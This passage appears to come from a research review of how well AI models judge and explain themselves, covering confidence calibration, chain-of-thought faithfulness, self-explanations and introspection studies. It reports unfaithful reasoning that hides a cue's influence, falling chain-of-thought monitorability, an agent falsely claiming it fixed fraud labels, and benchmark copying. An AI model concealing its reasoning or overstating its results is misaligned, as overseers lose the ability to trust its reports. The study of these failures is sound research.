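On the search tasks, low confidence was a better reason to intervene at the end of an attempt than midway. Overall, 62% of attempts failed. Of the attempts with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% failed, so low confidence at that stage was of little help in predicting failure. At the end, 95% of attempts below the same threshold had failed, although fewer than half of all failures fell below it. Li and colleagues also found that restarting a task after low final confidence produced more right answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps.

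Even the final confidence was much too high as a probability. It averaged 65%, while only 31% of attempts succeeded.

### Reviewing the finished work

Checking finished code ought to be easier than predicting whether an agent can write it. Kaddour and colleagues gave a second agent the finished change and let it explore the code but not run it. In another version, they told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

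| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After the task, agents' estimates exceeded their actual success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. Claude's estimates had a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.20 an agent would have scored by answering 27% every time. Overestimates were also more common than underestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

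Seeing the finished code didn't help any of the three models tell successes from failures, and discrimination was slightly lower than before the task. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of a browser setting's name. After seeing a tidy-looking solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

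The evidence for this explanation is weak, because 100 tasks aren't enough to compare AUROCs precisely. GPT's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. The differences were in the same direction for all three models, which is suggestive, but none is statistically significant. The overconfidence, however, is much too large for sampling error to explain.

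A second opinion from another company's model wouldn't have helped much. Before the tasks, the three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed for 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's code more highly than Gemini's, and the estimates were too high for every pairing of rater and code.

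The bug hunt reduced overconfidence, sometimes for good reasons. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change that looked sensible an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and the change did fail. On average, the bug hunt lowered Claude's confidence by 16 points on code that failed and by 8 on code that worked. It may therefore have found real faults, though this difference wasn't significant either.

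For GPT, the bug hunt lowered confidence by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, which is nearly the same as subtracting a constant. Platt calibration, which had also worked well on the simulated robot's estimates, cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug hunt only reduced it to 0.30 and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But Platt calibration requires a record of graded tasks and doesn't change the order of the estimates. With an AUROC of 0.58, GPT's corrected estimates must mostly be near 35%, so they are well calibrated but not much help in deciding which code to check.

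### Faults in the answer key

A test that rejects correct code will make an agent that judges its work accurately look overconfident. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions omit requirements or describe the wrong behaviour. An automated review with human supervision flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1%.

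How much of the overconfidence could this explain? As an extreme case, suppose that 30 of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks were broken, and that each of them hid a success:

| | Predicted after the task | Recorded success | Highest possible success | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 4 points |

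The overconfidence shrinks but doesn't disappear under the very generous assumption that the agents wrote correct code for every broken task and the tests rejected all of it. Some broken tasks instead have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. Weak tests and copying both inflate the recorded success rate, so correcting for them would make the agents look more overconfident.

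Claude's small remaining gap depends on the exact share of broken tasks. If that share is the engineers' 34.1%, Claude's highest possible success rate is 61%, the same as its prediction. A random sample of 100 tasks might also contain a few more broken ones than the benchmark as a whole. This objection doesn't apply to Gemini's overconfidence, because more than half of the sample would have to be broken to explain it.

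Faulty tests also lower AUROC. In the extreme case, 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures would really be successes, and a reviewer that identified working code perfectly would score only 0.77. If GPT had been as confident in those 30 as in the recorded successes, correct tests would raise its AUROC from 0.58 to about 0.65. That is still too low to decide which code can go unchecked.

### Models released since

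The models Kaddour and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and later ones solve many more of these tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent that always predicts 75% would look badly overconfident at the start and slightly underconfident at the end, even though its self-assessment had not improved. The gaps measured in early 2026 may therefore not apply to current models.

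*AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict their scores, rather than their probability of success, on the hidden tests of ProgramBench, another coding benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and their predictions had little correlation with the results. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, usually underrated its work, by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

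Newer models can still be poor judges of code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models accept or reject about 1,090 pieces of code each. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 92% of the correct code but also 77% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong code, but it accepted correct code at nearly the same rate, 42%. At those rates, Opus 5.5 would earn about 8 cents per contract on Barkan and colleagues' contracts, and Astra less than 1 cent. An agent that can't tell correct code from wrong code will struggle to judge its own, though reviewing code is only part of self-assessment.

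Agents also assess themselves implicitly when they report that a job is finished. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of software agents, the best model passed 52.2% of its attempts. One task was to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. A Claude Opus agent repaired more of the labels than a Claude Sonnet agent, but it failed the task. Its report opened with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known problems remained. This single case doesn't show how common such reports are.

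### Predicting success from the record of a run

One remedy leaves the agent as it is and trains a separate predictor on records of its past runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start with the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. They summarise these probabilities in 48 features of four kinds:

- how the model's confidence changes from one step to the next;
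- how much it fluctuates within a step;
- its level at the first and last steps;
- the number and length of the steps.

The predictor then combines the features x using weights w that it learns from graded runs:

confidence = σ(w · x + b)

The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple formula because graded runs are expensive to collect. With only 100 to 400 runs, larger neural networks gave less accurate and less stable results.

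They tested the method in January 2026 on models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of the predictor that discards unhelpful features, on SimpleQA (simple facts), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

| | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: predictor | AUROC: stated | AUROC: predictor |
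|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The predictor was better on every measure, but on the hardest test its calibration error fell almost to zero while its discrimination barely changed. This shows that much of the improvement can come from learning to expect failure.

The predictor's confidence also isn't always well calibrated on new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on simple factual questions and applied it to a similar set, it did slightly better than one trained on that set. When they trained it on a broad multiple-choice exam and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, it still ranked the runs as well as before (an AUROC of 0.645), but its calibration error rose to 0.504. A developer who moves such a predictor to harder tasks would need to recalibrate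 it. A version trained on seven datasets at once was better calibrated on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that weren't in its training data, than one trained on GAIA itself (a calibration error of 0.118 against 0.142), though its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686).

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) tested the method on three small coding models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from DeepSeek. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across nine combinations of model and task. At least one of the paper's own two methods, which read the model's internal activations, did better in every combination, and the higher of their two scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. Token probabilities evidently miss some of the available information, though few outsiders can read a commercial model's activations.

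### Training an agent on how its attempts end

The other remedy changes the agent's own stated confidence. In October 2026, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to give its chance of eventual success at every step. The agent attempts each training task six times. When an attempt ends, every step in it earns a reward based on the final outcome:

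reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the confidence stated at that step, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and the agent's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of success. If it succeeds 20% of the time, a stated confidence of 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, while 80% gives 0.48. Hathidara scores each step against the final outcome because there are often many ways to finish a task, so it may be unclear whether an individual step was correct.

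Hathidara tried four versions of this reward on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that most attempts fail. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts run longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts.

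Failed attempts also make AUROC hard to interpret because they run longer, so reaching a late step is itself a sign of failure. On recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. Hathidara therefore looked separately at the first three steps, where the step number is of little use for predicting failure. Training raised AUROC on these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

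On ALFWorld, the gain came from the agent learning to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. Training didn't reliably improve its ability to tell successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. The agent's confidence after training could therefore help an owner decide which household chores to give it, but not when to abandon an attempt and start again. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did make the agent better at comparing attempts, but only in the early steps.

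## Checking a model's account of itself against what it does

An evaluator can check an agent's stated chance of success against how the attempt ends, but there is no such outcome for a model's explanation of its own answer. An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that it sounds reasonable, without being *faithful* to the computation that produced the answer. MYCIN largely avoided this problem by printing the rules it ran, but nobody can yet follow a language model's whole computation to see whether an explanation matches it.

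Researchers therefore treat a model's explanation as a claim about its behaviour. If a model attributes its diagnosis to a patient's age, changing the age should affect the diagnosis, and changing a factor it called irrelevant should not.

### Adding a cue to the prompt

The most common test adds to the prompt a cue that is likely to sway the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation acknowledges the cue's influence. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran this test on multiple-choice questions. One question was which culture was known as the temple-mound builders, and the right answer was A, Mississippian.

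1. The model writes out its reasoning and picks A.
2. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, Hohokam.
3. If the model now picks B, the case counts as a switch. The researchers set aside every case in which the cue made no difference.
4. A second language model reads the reasoning behind each switched answer and decides whether it credits the professor with the change. Repeating the professor's opinion isn't enough.

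One model explained its switch faithfully, writing that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. An unfaithful response asserted that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and grew maize and squash, then concluded that the answer was B. Someone who read only that response would have no reason to suspect that the professor had influenced the answer.

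The score is the share of switched answers that the model's reasoning attributes to the cue. If a cue switches 200 answers and the reasoning attributes 118 of them to it, the score is 59%.

Chua and Evans took the test from Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 made up reasons for their switched answers without mentioning the cue. Researchers at Anthropic also used hidden hints in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary models that had only been asked to think step by step:

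| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the cued answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the cued answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| The cued answer, planted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Reasoning models did much better on most cues, though they still failed to mention the black square in most cases. When models changed their answer after a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost none of either kind gave the user's doubt as the reason.

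Chua and Evans suspect that training explains much of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Developers of ordinary models have usually rewarded the whole response for appealing to people, and a confident argument for B may look better than admitting deference. To test this explanation, Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, and it strongly preferred the unfaithful ones. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a substitute for reward systems that the companies have not released.

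One weakness of the scores is that models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Chua and Evans found that this happened in about 1% to 5% of cases, and their cues switched roughly 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. For the weakest cues, a noticeable share of the "unfaithful" cases may therefore be switches that the cue didn't cause.

The scores also depend on the form of the cue. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) gave reasoning models hints on maths problems. The models acknowledged a correct hint more than 80% of the time when it was an equation, but often less than 10% of the time when it was only the answer, even though that hint made them more accurate. A model's "faithfulness rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cue produced it.

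The test is also better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. If the professor's opinion changed the answer, an explanation that omits it leaves out an important factor. But an explanation that acknowledges the opinion's influence could still be wrong about everything else.

Developers care about these results partly because they hope to catch harmful plans by reading a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. *Chain-of-thought monitorability* is how well this works, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it was lower for GPT-6 Astra.

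### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

As models improve, planted cues change their answers less often, so researchers have fewer changed answers to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, which is another language model, sees the original patient, the diagnosis and a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age and blood pressure. It predicts the first model's diagnosis for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues then measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

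normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, which means the explanations corrected 30% of the observer's errors.

Mayne and colleagues drew 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The second case in most pairs was a real record, because invented ones can be medically absurd. Explanations from all 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped the observers. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

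This is evidence in favour of self-explanations, and it comes from ordinary cases instead of traps. But the gain averaged 43% on diabetes and only 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let a car kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to the principle it had cited.

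Explanations like this one, which left all five observers with the wrong prediction, made up about 6% to 9% of those from larger models and up to 15% of those from the smallest. Some of these errors are not caused by the explanation, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, because of this randomness, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 78% for one model and 91% for another. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

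Deliberate concealment of bias doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person's education or occupation differed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

An explanation could also help an observer without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

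| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations helped observers more than another model's explanations did, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign of privileged access. The advantage is statistically reliable but small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was how a capable model would justify that answer. This may still be accurate information, because models trained on similar text could well use similar criteria.

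The observers in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. They saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. When they were also shown GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

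There were only 700 predictions with explanations and 700 without, so a two-point gain could easily be chance. The increase in confidence was much larger, though part of it might come from seeing the questions a second time. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but they could also distract. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous.

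Language models used as judges gained far more from the same kind of explanation, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions people also answered, the judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance for yes/no answers. Mayne and colleagues' results therefore may not carry over to human users.

### Reports that change when the task doesn't

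Models also describe how they are doing, with remarks such as "I'm stuck" or "I feel more confident now". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests such reports for *semantic invariance*, which means that they stay the same when only the wording around a task changes.

Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time with a new requirement. With every action, the model had to describe its state in words and rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider uses the term only for this rating and does not claim that the models feel anything.

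In half of the main runs, the model also had a tool that supposedly cleared internal caches and reset its "processing state" to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. In the other runs, the model had a tool that reported that the system was running normally. The table gives the average change in the rating between the tool call and the next action.

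| | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

All four models reported less distress after the fake reset, though they were no closer to finishing. In one case, Opus went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". The effect persisted when Szeider replaced the soothing message with a neutral one, so the tool's description was enough to produce it.

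The neutral tool is an imperfect control because the reset tool's description invited models to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain". Models may therefore have tended to use the reset tool when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. Ratings over whole sessions avoid this problem because they don't depend on when a model used the tool. Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points over a session with the neutral tool but only 1.26 with the reset tool. Opus and GPT-5.1 showed similar differences, while Gemini's was slight.

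Szeider leaves open whether the reports are unfaithful. The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset, or the description may have changed something in their processing that they then reported correctly, much as a sugar pill can reduce the pain a patient feels. The main experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the models rated their own state rather than their progress.

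In a further condition, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, and warned them that any talk of "baseline" or "strain" was cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after the reset, although every submission had failed. Opus never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell. So for two of the four models, the rating was a poor measure of what they had been told to report. A developer who wants an agent to stop and ask for help when it reports being stuck should first check that a positively worded tool description doesn't suppress the report.

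### Planting a cause that nobody could guess

A model's explanation is easier to judge when researchers already know the right one. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then asked the models to describe those preferences.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. "Macbeth" chooses between condos, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators. The options always differ in five attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character picks whichever option has the higher total:

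score of an option = Σ (weight of attribute × value of attribute)

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos are equal in every other way. The first scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceilings, so its total is 72 − 48 = 24. The second scores 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 40 − 6 = 34. Macbeth therefore takes the darker condo with lower ceilings, which few real buyers would do.

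The models trained on 50 of each character's choices but never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and inferred from these which weights they were using. These weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as each character and to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Because the sessions were separate, the models could not infer the weights by looking back at their own choices.

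The weights the models stated correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for versions of the models without the special training.

Random weights make this a stronger test than most. A model that says it prefers condos with plenty of light may be right only because most people do and it has read a lot about what people like. That general knowledge wouldn't help it guess a randomly assigned preference, such as Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings. The weights also allow partial credit, whereas a cue test measures only whether the explanation mentions the cue.

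Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report weights accurately for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, so its effect was not limited to the planted ones. But a correlation of 0.74 leaves nearly half of the variation in the weights unexplained.

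Even accurate reports don't show that a model is observing its own decision process, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether it is. The model may have learned facts about Macbeth from the examples, as a reader learns about a character in a novel, and used them both to make choices and to describe how it makes them. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the models also improved at reporting their existing preferences, which don't belong to an invented character.

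### Nine kinds of question about one's own behaviour

Weights are only one thing a model might know about itself. *Self-modelling* is the broader ability to answer questions about one's own behaviour correctly, by whatever means. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested it in 18 models with nine types of question:

| Type | Question to the model | Answer |
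|---|---|---|
| Flip decision | Will this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no |
| Flip rate | How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Number |
| Perturbation choice | Which of these three edits is most likely to change it? | Multiple choice |
| Component attribution | Which part of the prompt would matter most if removed? | Multiple choice |
| Edit proposal | Write an edit that would change your answer. | Text |
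| Output prediction | What exactly will you write in reply to this prompt? | Text |
| Feature rate | How likely is this feature to appear in your output? | Number |
| Self-accuracy | How likely are you to answer this correctly? | Number |
| Confidence recall | What was your confidence in the answer to this prompt? | Number |

Zeng and colleagues took their prompts from existing tests of maths, coding, safety and social bias. They ran the model several times on each prompt to see what it does, then separately asked it about its behaviour.

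Strong models made some surprising mistakes in predicting their own behaviour. In one maths problem, adding a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change. In a coding problem, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, because using one was the standard approach. Only one of its five samples did. Such predictions are scored as one minus the squared error, so this one scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but they are enough to rule out a rate near 92%.

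Raw scores can make a model look far more self-aware than it is. If an edit changes a model's answers in 5% of cases, the model can score 0.95 on flip decisions by always answering "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a baseline that uses only the model's overall tendencies. The baseline always gives the most common answer for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and the average for numbers.

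skill = model's score − simple guesser's score

A skill of 0 means that the model knows nothing about individual cases beyond the overall pattern. The following invented models show how this changes the picture:

| | Answers that flip | Score | Guesser's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, always says "no" | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Model Y | 5% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Model Z | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

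X has a higher raw score than Z but no skill. The skill score is less satisfactory for comparing Y and Z. Each avoids 40% of the guesser's errors, yet Z's skill is ten times Y's, because Y's answers rarely flip and its skill therefore can't exceed 0.05. Mayne and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by dividing by the room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues found that some small and mid-sized models beat stronger ones on flip decisions. The limit on skill may be part of the reason, if the stronger models' answers flip less often.

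On the whole, the models had some skill but scored far below the maximum, and the best model on one type of question was often not the best on another.

### Training for self-modelling

Zeng and colleagues then tried to train the skill. They took prompts from roughly 100 public datasets, none of them used in the benchmark, and had a helper model propose edits that might change the answer. They ran the model on both versions of each prompt to see whether its answer changed, and used the result as the correct answer to a training question. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it tries an answer and receives a reward that depends on how good the answer was.

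Training on a mixture of question types raised overall skill in all three open-weight models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. It also worked on Qwen models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training on one type of question often improved performance on other types too, though unevenly. Training a model to imitate correct answers, without reinforcement learning, did not transfer reliably.

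A harder experiment trained models to predict how an edit early in a long conversation would change a judge's rating of their later behaviour, such as self-preservation. The training improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the ordinary benchmark but made Qwen worse. The skill can evidently carry over to quite different questions, but not reliably.

The models might have become better at observing themselves, or they might have learned which edits tend to sway language models in general. Zeng and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by having the trained Llama predict Qwen's behaviour, and Qwen predict Llama's. If Llama had special information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than Qwen does, but Qwen could beat it. The evidence is mixed, however, because self-prediction did have an advantage when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS on questions about flip rates. They conclude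 that success depends at least as much on a model's general ability as on whose behaviour it is predicting, and they do not claim that the training produces introspection.

The source of the prediction doesn't matter to someone who only wants a warning that a prompt is fragile, but it matters more to someone who wants to learn something about a model that a capable outsider couldn't work out.

### Explanations that follow later changes in behaviour

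Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. The correct explanations describe the model as it was before this training, so a model that learned them perfectly could describe its earlier behavior instead of its current behavior.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this often doesn't happen. In *Introspective Coupling*, they trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions of the form "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" One part of the training taught it the right explanations for the original model. A second part discouraged its answers to ordinary questions from moving away from the original model's:

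total penalty = errors in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The constant λ sets the strength of the second part. Even with this part, training still changed some of the model's behaviour. For example, if the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, the training label would be "the answer would change to B". If the trained model answers B either way, that label is out of date, and the faithful explanation would be "the answer would not change".

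Guo and colleagues looked at new examples where the original and current behaviour needed different explanations. The trained model gave the explanation that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints. It did so 82% of the time for moral judgements of Reddit posts, where the cue was whether the story was framed in the first or third person, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request, where the cue was the user's stated role. The researchers call this tendency *introspective coupling*. It disappeared when they set λ to zero, and the model's explanations then fitted the original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

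The explanations also reflected changes in the model's behavior that came from training on other material. Guo and colleagues taught a model made-up answers to nonsense questions during the same training, without giving it explanations for them. The model then correctly said, 90.5% of the time, how removing a hint would change its answers to those questions. For nonsense questions it had never seen, it was correct 79.8% of the time. A model without the nonsense training predicted these changes no better than chance. Training on more ordinary material, including sympathetic conversations that made the model more inclined to agree with users, gave similar results.

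In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues updated the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right and collapsed at 60%. This threshold can't be universal. When they used labels from Llama, which agreed with those for the original Qwen on only 53% of examples, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, though their accuracy dropped from 88% to 69%. Llama's explanations probably differ from Qwen's more systematically than random errors do.

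Guo and colleagues interpret coupling as a possible form of privileged access. This need not contradict Zeng and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, because the two studies make different comparisons. Zeng and colleagues compare different models' predictions of the same behaviour, while Guo and colleagues test whether a model's explanations fit its present or its past behaviour. Llama's explanations could follow every change in its behaviour, and Qwen could still predict Llama better because it is a stronger model.

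The results from the nonsense questions are inconclusive because the outside model that failed to predict the new answers had never seen them, so it had less information than the model it was compared with. A fairer comparison would let a second model study the new answers and then try to predict how removing the hint would change them.

Coupling also has a fairly modest explanation. The question about the hint includes the whole original prompt, so the model can compute what it would answer without the hint and report that. Guo and colleagues found some support for this when they copied internal activations from one prompt to another. Copies that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained with λ at zero. Using the same computation for the answer and the explanation would keep explanations up to date automatically.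 But Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model can predict its own answer this way without any information about why it gives that answer.

The studies agree that developers may be able to keep using old training labels as a model changes. Zeng and colleagues found that refreshing the labels made no significant difference, which they think is because the model's behaviour had changed little. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that old labels may work even when behaviour has shifted somewhat, which would make this sort of training much cheaper. However, their models each learned a single task with a single kind of cue, and an everyday assistant would have to explain answers that depend on many parts of a prompt at once.

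## Experiments on whether models can report their internal states

A model can describe itself correctly without examining its internal states. If someone asks an assistant whether it would help write a scam email, the correct answer is probably "no", but anyone who knows how companies train assistants could have given it. To claim that a model examines its internal states, researchers need evidence of privileged access, meaning that the model can report facts about itself that an outsider could not infer. Whether they find it depends on how much information they give the outsider.

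### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on the first model's responses to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second did, which the researchers took as evidence that it had privileged access to information about itself.

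Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) point out that a model could do this by *self-simulation*, a possibility that Binder and colleagues also recognised. The model works out internally what it would reply, then checks that reply for the property in question, such as politeness. The outsider can't do this, so self-simulation involves privileged access, though only to what the model would say.

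Two 2025 papers by Song and colleagues set a stricter standard for showing that a model has special access to itself. In one, they found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. Since every model resembles itself most, it should have some advantage at self-prediction even without access to its internal states. For example, a model might predict 50% of a distant model's answers, 60% of a close relative's and 65% of its own. If the trend across other models would give 65% for an identical model, similarity accounts for the whole advantage. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

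Their other paper defines introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about an AI's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. Self-prediction may often not meet this definition, because an outsider can run the model once on the prompt and look at the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker comparison, in which the other models had not been trained on the target model's behaviour. One task was to predict a particular word of the target's response, such as the fifth, without first writing the response. Another was to identify which of five versions of a question had produced a given response. Models were better on average at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (p = 0.021), but similarity between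 predictor and target could explain this advantage too.

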